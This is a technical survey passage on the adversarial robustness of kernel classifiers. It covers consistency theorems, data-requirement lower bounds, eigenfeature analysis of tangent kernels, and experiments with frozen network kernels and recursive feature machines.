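More training images reduce s, so a kernel classifier might become robust as the training set grows. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, proved that some do when the classes are more than 2r apart, with robust accuracy approaching 100% at any budget below r. For closer classes, they first remove as few training examples as possible to restore the separation. At the usual budgets, this step would remove nothing from MNIST or CIFAR-10 because their training classes are already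 far enough apart.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021), dropped the fixed budget. Their target is a classifier that gives each possible input its most probable label, and gives any other point the label of the nearest such input. No equally accurate classifier can have strictly larger robust regions around every input. They proved that a kernel classifier converges to this target under four conditions, where n is the number of examples, d the dimension, h the kernel width and K(t) the similarity at a distance of t widths:

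1. K decreases with distance, and its integral over the input space is finite.
2. As n grows, h shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that nhᵈ still goes to infinity.
3. For any c > 1, the ratio K(ct)/K(t) goes to zero as t grows.
4. For any fixed distance t, (n/log n)·K(t/h) goes to infinity.

The third condition stops distant images from outvoting near ones. Suppose an attacked image is at distance 1 from its own class and 1.5 from the other. With a Gaussian kernel, the nearer class's advantage grows without limit as h shrinks. If the kernel instead decays as a power of the distance, the advantage approaches a constant, so the classifier can pick the farther class when that class has many more examples nearby, however much data we collect.

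The fourth condition keeps the kernel wide enough for many examples to influence the prediction at every point. For the Gaussian kernel, the width h must shrink more slowly than 1/√(log n). At that rate, halving h requires raising the number of images to the fourth power, from 60,000 to about 10¹⁹. For the Laplacian kernel, it requires only squaring the number, to 3.6 billion. The second condition looks even more demanding, since halving h on 784-pixel images divides hᵈ by 2⁷⁸⁴. Images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so the real requirement is surely milder, but the theorem can't support any useful conclusion about 60,000 images.

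In a small test on synthetic data with 20% of the labels wrong, an exponential kernel approached the best possible robust accuracy of 80% at all three attack sizes. A polynomially decaying kernel had good clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy fell as the attacks grew. Misleading gradients can't explain the difference because the attack was a grid search. However, each result averages only three trials of 20 test points.

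These "kernel classifiers" are also simpler than support vector machines. They set every weight αᵢ to the label yᵢ, divide the weighted sum by the sum of the similarities, and take the sign. Kernel ridge regression approaches the same predictions when its penalty λ is very large, and Yadav and colleagues saw robustness improve at such penalties on the greyscale image sets.

The theorem covers neither the learned weights nor the constant b of a support vector machine, and the constant can substantially reduce robust accuracy. In an example from the 2020 paper, one class fills the interval from 0 to 0.25 and the other the interval from 0.5 to 1. A histogram classifier splits the line into cells and labels each by a vote of the training examples in it. The gap between the classes contains no examples, so it gets a default label. Clean accuracy is perfect, but robust accuracy stays at 80% for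 a budget of 0.1, because the default label extends right up to the edge of the class with the other label. With a narrow kernel, b sets the label in the gap in the same way.

### How much data robustness needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification problem where one training example is enough for clean accuracy but far too little for robustness. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is yθ plus independent noise in each of d coordinates. The entries of θ are about 1 in size, while the noise has a standard deviation of c·d^(1/4) for a small constant c. Multiplying a single training example by its label gives a weight vector w, and the linear classifier sign(w·x) is 99% accurate.

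The effect of an attack on this classifier is easy to estimate:

- A new positive input has a score of about d.
- An ℓ∞ attacker lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With one example, the weights are mostly noise, so the score falls by about 0.8εc·d^(5/4).
- The attack therefore succeeds once 0.8εc·d^(1/4) is greater than 1.
- Averaging n examples divides the noise in w by √n, so the attack fails again when n is larger than about 0.64c²ε²√d.

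Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can avoid this data requirement. If n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, any algorithm's expected robust accuracy is at most slightly above the 50% that random guessing achieves on two classes. The bound applies to every kernel and every robust loss. In this problem, a lack of data is enough to make an accurate classifier fail completely under attack, even though a robust classifier exists (the one with w = θ).

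Real images aren't Gaussian clouds, though, and the unspecified constants prevent us from turning the theorem into a number of images.

How many extra training examples robustness requires also depends on the data. In a second problem by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each coordinate back to +1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is then enough. MNIST is similar because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. Adding a rounding step to a network made it nearly as robust to perturbations of up to 0.1 as the state of the art at the time.

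Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before computing the similarities should also work for a Gaussian kernel. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 could then flip only pixels with values between 0.2 and 0.8. PGD would be useless for testing this classifier because the gradient would be zero almost everywhere. The test would have to search over which grey pixels to flip.

On CIFAR-10, a large robustly trained network classified almost all the training images correctly under attack. On test images, its accuracy was 87% without an attack and 47% with one. Robust accuracy on training images is therefore poor evidence of robustness on new images, at least for that network.

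*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a more extreme example. The sign of the last coordinate always equals the label, so a linear classifier gets 100% clean accuracy. A perfectly robust classifier also exists, but if the attacker can flip that sign, it has to use the other d − 1 coordinates, where the label may follow any binary function on the corners of a hypercube. Such a function has a separate value at each of the 2^(d−1) corners, and a training example reveals only one of them.

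The obstacle may also be computing time. *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for a broad set of tasks, relatively few examples are enough to find a robust classifier if one exists, although the search may take exponential time. It also constructs two tasks in which learning a robust classifier is computationally intractable. The convex robust losses for kernels avoid a long search only because they don't minimize the exact worst-case loss.

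### Why training may prefer a fragile classifier

Even with enough data, ordinary training optimizes for clean accuracy, which Wang expected to be misaligned with robustness. To see how the two can conflict, suppose images differ along two directions, one fine and one coarse. Along the fine direction, the classes are only 0.5 apart, but an image's position always matches its label. Along the coarse direction, the classes are 4 apart, but 10% of the images are on the wrong side.

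A classifier that uses only the fine direction has 100% clean accuracy. Its boundary is 0.25 from every image, so an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 reduces its accuracy to zero. A classifier that uses only the coarse direction has 90% accuracy with or without the attack. Training for clean accuracy and choosing the kernel width by clean validation accuracy both favour the classifier that uses the fine direction.

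This doesn't prove that accuracy and robustness conflict on real images. Yang and colleagues argue that they needn't conflict when the classes are separated, and attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods. Both views can be right, because a classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist even if training for clean accuracy doesn't favor it.

### Robust and non-robust kernel features

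Tsilivis and Kempe looked for fine and coarse directions inside kernel classifiers themselves. Let K be the table of similarities between the training images, with eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues μᵢ. The score from kernel regression without a penalty is then a sum of separate functions, or features:

fᵢ(x) = (vᵢ·Y / μᵢ) · (K(x, X)·vᵢ)

Here, a feature is useful if its sign alone predicts the label better than guessing, and robust if an attack on it can't reduce its accuracy to around zero. The robustness requirement is weak, since a two-class feature with 20% accuracy under attack would meet it, even though a constant classifier gets 50%.

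They computed these features for the neural tangent kernels of several fully connected and convolutional networks, using MNIST and the car and airplane images from CIFAR-10. Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and some clearly corresponded to visual properties, such as an image's dominant colour or its horizontal edges. Many others were useful but not robust, including some that looked like noise and ranked thousands of places down by eigenvalue.

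A possible reason is that the norm of fᵢ is |vᵢ·Y|/√μᵢ, so for the same agreement with the labels, a feature with a smaller eigenvalue has a larger norm and can change faster as the image changes. Kernel ridge regression divides by μᵢ + λ instead of μᵢ, which multiplies each feature by μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ). With λ = 1, a feature with an eigenvalue of 100 keeps about 99% of its strength, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.01 keeps about 1%. That would explain why a large λ can improve robustness and reduce clean accuracy. The algebra is the same for Gaussian and Laplacian kernels, though Tsilivis and Kempe measured only tangent kernels.

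Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect, because gradient descent fits the features with large eigenvalues first. In wide networks trained on images of cars and airplanes, robust accuracy fell to 0% as training continued.

Tsilivis and Kempe tried keeping only the robust features as a defence, but they couldn't find a selection that gave non-trivial accuracy without losing robustness. A fixed kernel may not have enough robust features, which is a reason to change the kernel.

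### Kernels taken from trained networks

A network's tangent kernel for two images is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. In a finite network, this kernel changes during training. Tsilivis and Kempe found that during robust training it changes quickly at first and then stays fairly stable, and that it puts more weight on the top 20 eigenvalues than after ordinary training.

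In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022), Loo, Hasani and colleagues tested whether the robustness comes from the kernel. They trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and froze its kernel. They discarded the network's predictions and trained a new classifier that is linear in the frozen kernel's feature space. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD at 4/255, in percent, averaged over three runs.

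| Source of the kernel | New classifier, ordinary training | New classifier, robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 34.1 / 0.0 | 10.5 / 6.3 |
| Ordinarily trained network | 85.1 / 41.4 | 84.9 / 76.2 |
| Robustly trained network | 79.7 / 55.5 | 81.2 / 57.5 |

With ordinary training, a classifier using the untrained network's kernel learns something about the images but gets none right under attack. Robust training reduces its accuracy to about chance, even on clean images. The classifier thus fails completely despite robust training, at only half the usual attack budget for CIFAR-10. Changing the kernel prevents this failure with the same budget and image set, so neither the budget nor the images can be the whole cause.

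A classifier trained only on unattacked images reached 55.5% robust accuracy when it used the fixed kernel of a robustly trained network. The network itself, with robust training throughout, scored 51.8%. Taking the kernel after only ten rounds of robust training raised the classifier's score to 62.1%. When Loo and colleagues let the kernel keep changing during ordinary training, that score fell to about 45%, so freezing the kernel seems to matter.

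The 76.2% score is harder to trust. It comes from the kernel of an ordinarily trained network, yet it is almost 19 points higher than the score for the robustly trained network's kernel under the same second stage. Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation for this, and they warn that PGD was designed for ordinary networks and is unproven against these classifiers. The adv-KIP networks also looked robust under PGD until stronger attacks broke them, so this result needs to be tested against stronger attacks too.

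### Recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine learns its kernel without a neural network. It replaces the distance between two images with one that a matrix M stretches in some directions and shrinks in others. Yadav and colleagues trained these machines as follows:

1. Start with the ordinary kernel and fit kernel ridge regression.
2. Compute the gradient of each score at every training image.
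3. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose and average the results to get the new M.
4. Fit the classifier again with the new distance, and repeat up to five times.

On SVHN, this improved clean accuracy by 20 points but made the classifier much less robust. Both classifiers in the table use a Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.05, and the figures are percentages of test images under ℓ∞ attack.

| Budget | Gaussian kernel | With feature learning |
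|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 62.6 | 82.5 |
| 1/255 | 58.2 | 71.1 |
| 2/255 | 53.9 | 56.6 |
| 4/255 | 46.0 | 36.1 |
| 8/255 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| 12/255 | 27.6 | 16.3 |
| 20/255 | 21.3 | 9.8 |
| 55/255 | 13.6 | 1.4 |

Feature learning helps at attack budgets up to 2/255 and hurts at 4/255 and above. At 8/255, the original kernel still correctly classifies 55% of the images it got right without an attack, while the feature-learning version does so for 26%. Yadav and colleagues describe the Gaussian feature machine as the best model on SVHN and its loss of robustness as small, but their table supports this only for the smallest budgets.

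About 20% of SVHN's test images show the digit 1, so a classifier that always answers "1" would be about 20% accurate, provided the test set keeps its usual proportions. The feature machine's accuracy is barely above this level at 8/255 and below it at 12/255. The original kernel's accuracy stays above this level until somewhere between 20/255 and 32/255.

However, the original kernel's scores may be too high. A σ of 0.05 is the narrowest in the study, and narrow kernels are the most likely to make PGD overestimate robustness. The study's SPSA checks don't include SVHN. The matrix M also changes the kernel's effective width, so the two classifiers may differ in width even with the same σ. Some of the gap could come from PGD working better on the feature machine.

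Results were similar on other image sets, though. Laplacian ridge regression was more robust than its feature-learning version across attack budgets on KMNIST and QMNIST, and the two were about equally robust on FashionMNIST. More rounds of feature learning generally made the feature-learning version less robust.

The earlier example with a fine and a coarse direction suggests why. The score has to rise by 2, from −1 to +1, between the classes. That takes a slope of 4 along the fine direction, where the classes are 0.5 apart, but only 0.5 along the coarse direction, where they are 4 apart. The update for M squares these slopes, so the fine direction gets 64 times as much weight. This makes the fine direction even easier for the next classifier to use. Clean accuracy rises, but the boundary ends up closer to the images.

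Adversarial training changes the result. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move any image across the fine direction, so that direction no longer helps predict the label. A classifier trained on attacked images has to use the coarse direction, and its gradients would make M stretch that direction instead.

The results from trained networks only partly fit this account. With ordinary training in the second stage, the robustly trained network's kernel did better than the ordinary network's kernel, by 55.5% to 41.4%. But the ordinary network's kernel was still far more robust than the untrained kernel, so learning features for clean accuracy can also help. The untrained kernel classified photographs poorly even without an attack, and its robust accuracy could not exceed its clean accuracy of 34.1%. Feature learning on SVHN helped at small budgets for the same reason.

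Yadav and colleagues computed M only from classifiers with ordinary training. Repeating the SVHN test with M computed from a robustly trained classifier's gradients at attacked images would show whether feature learning is harmful there because of the clean objective.
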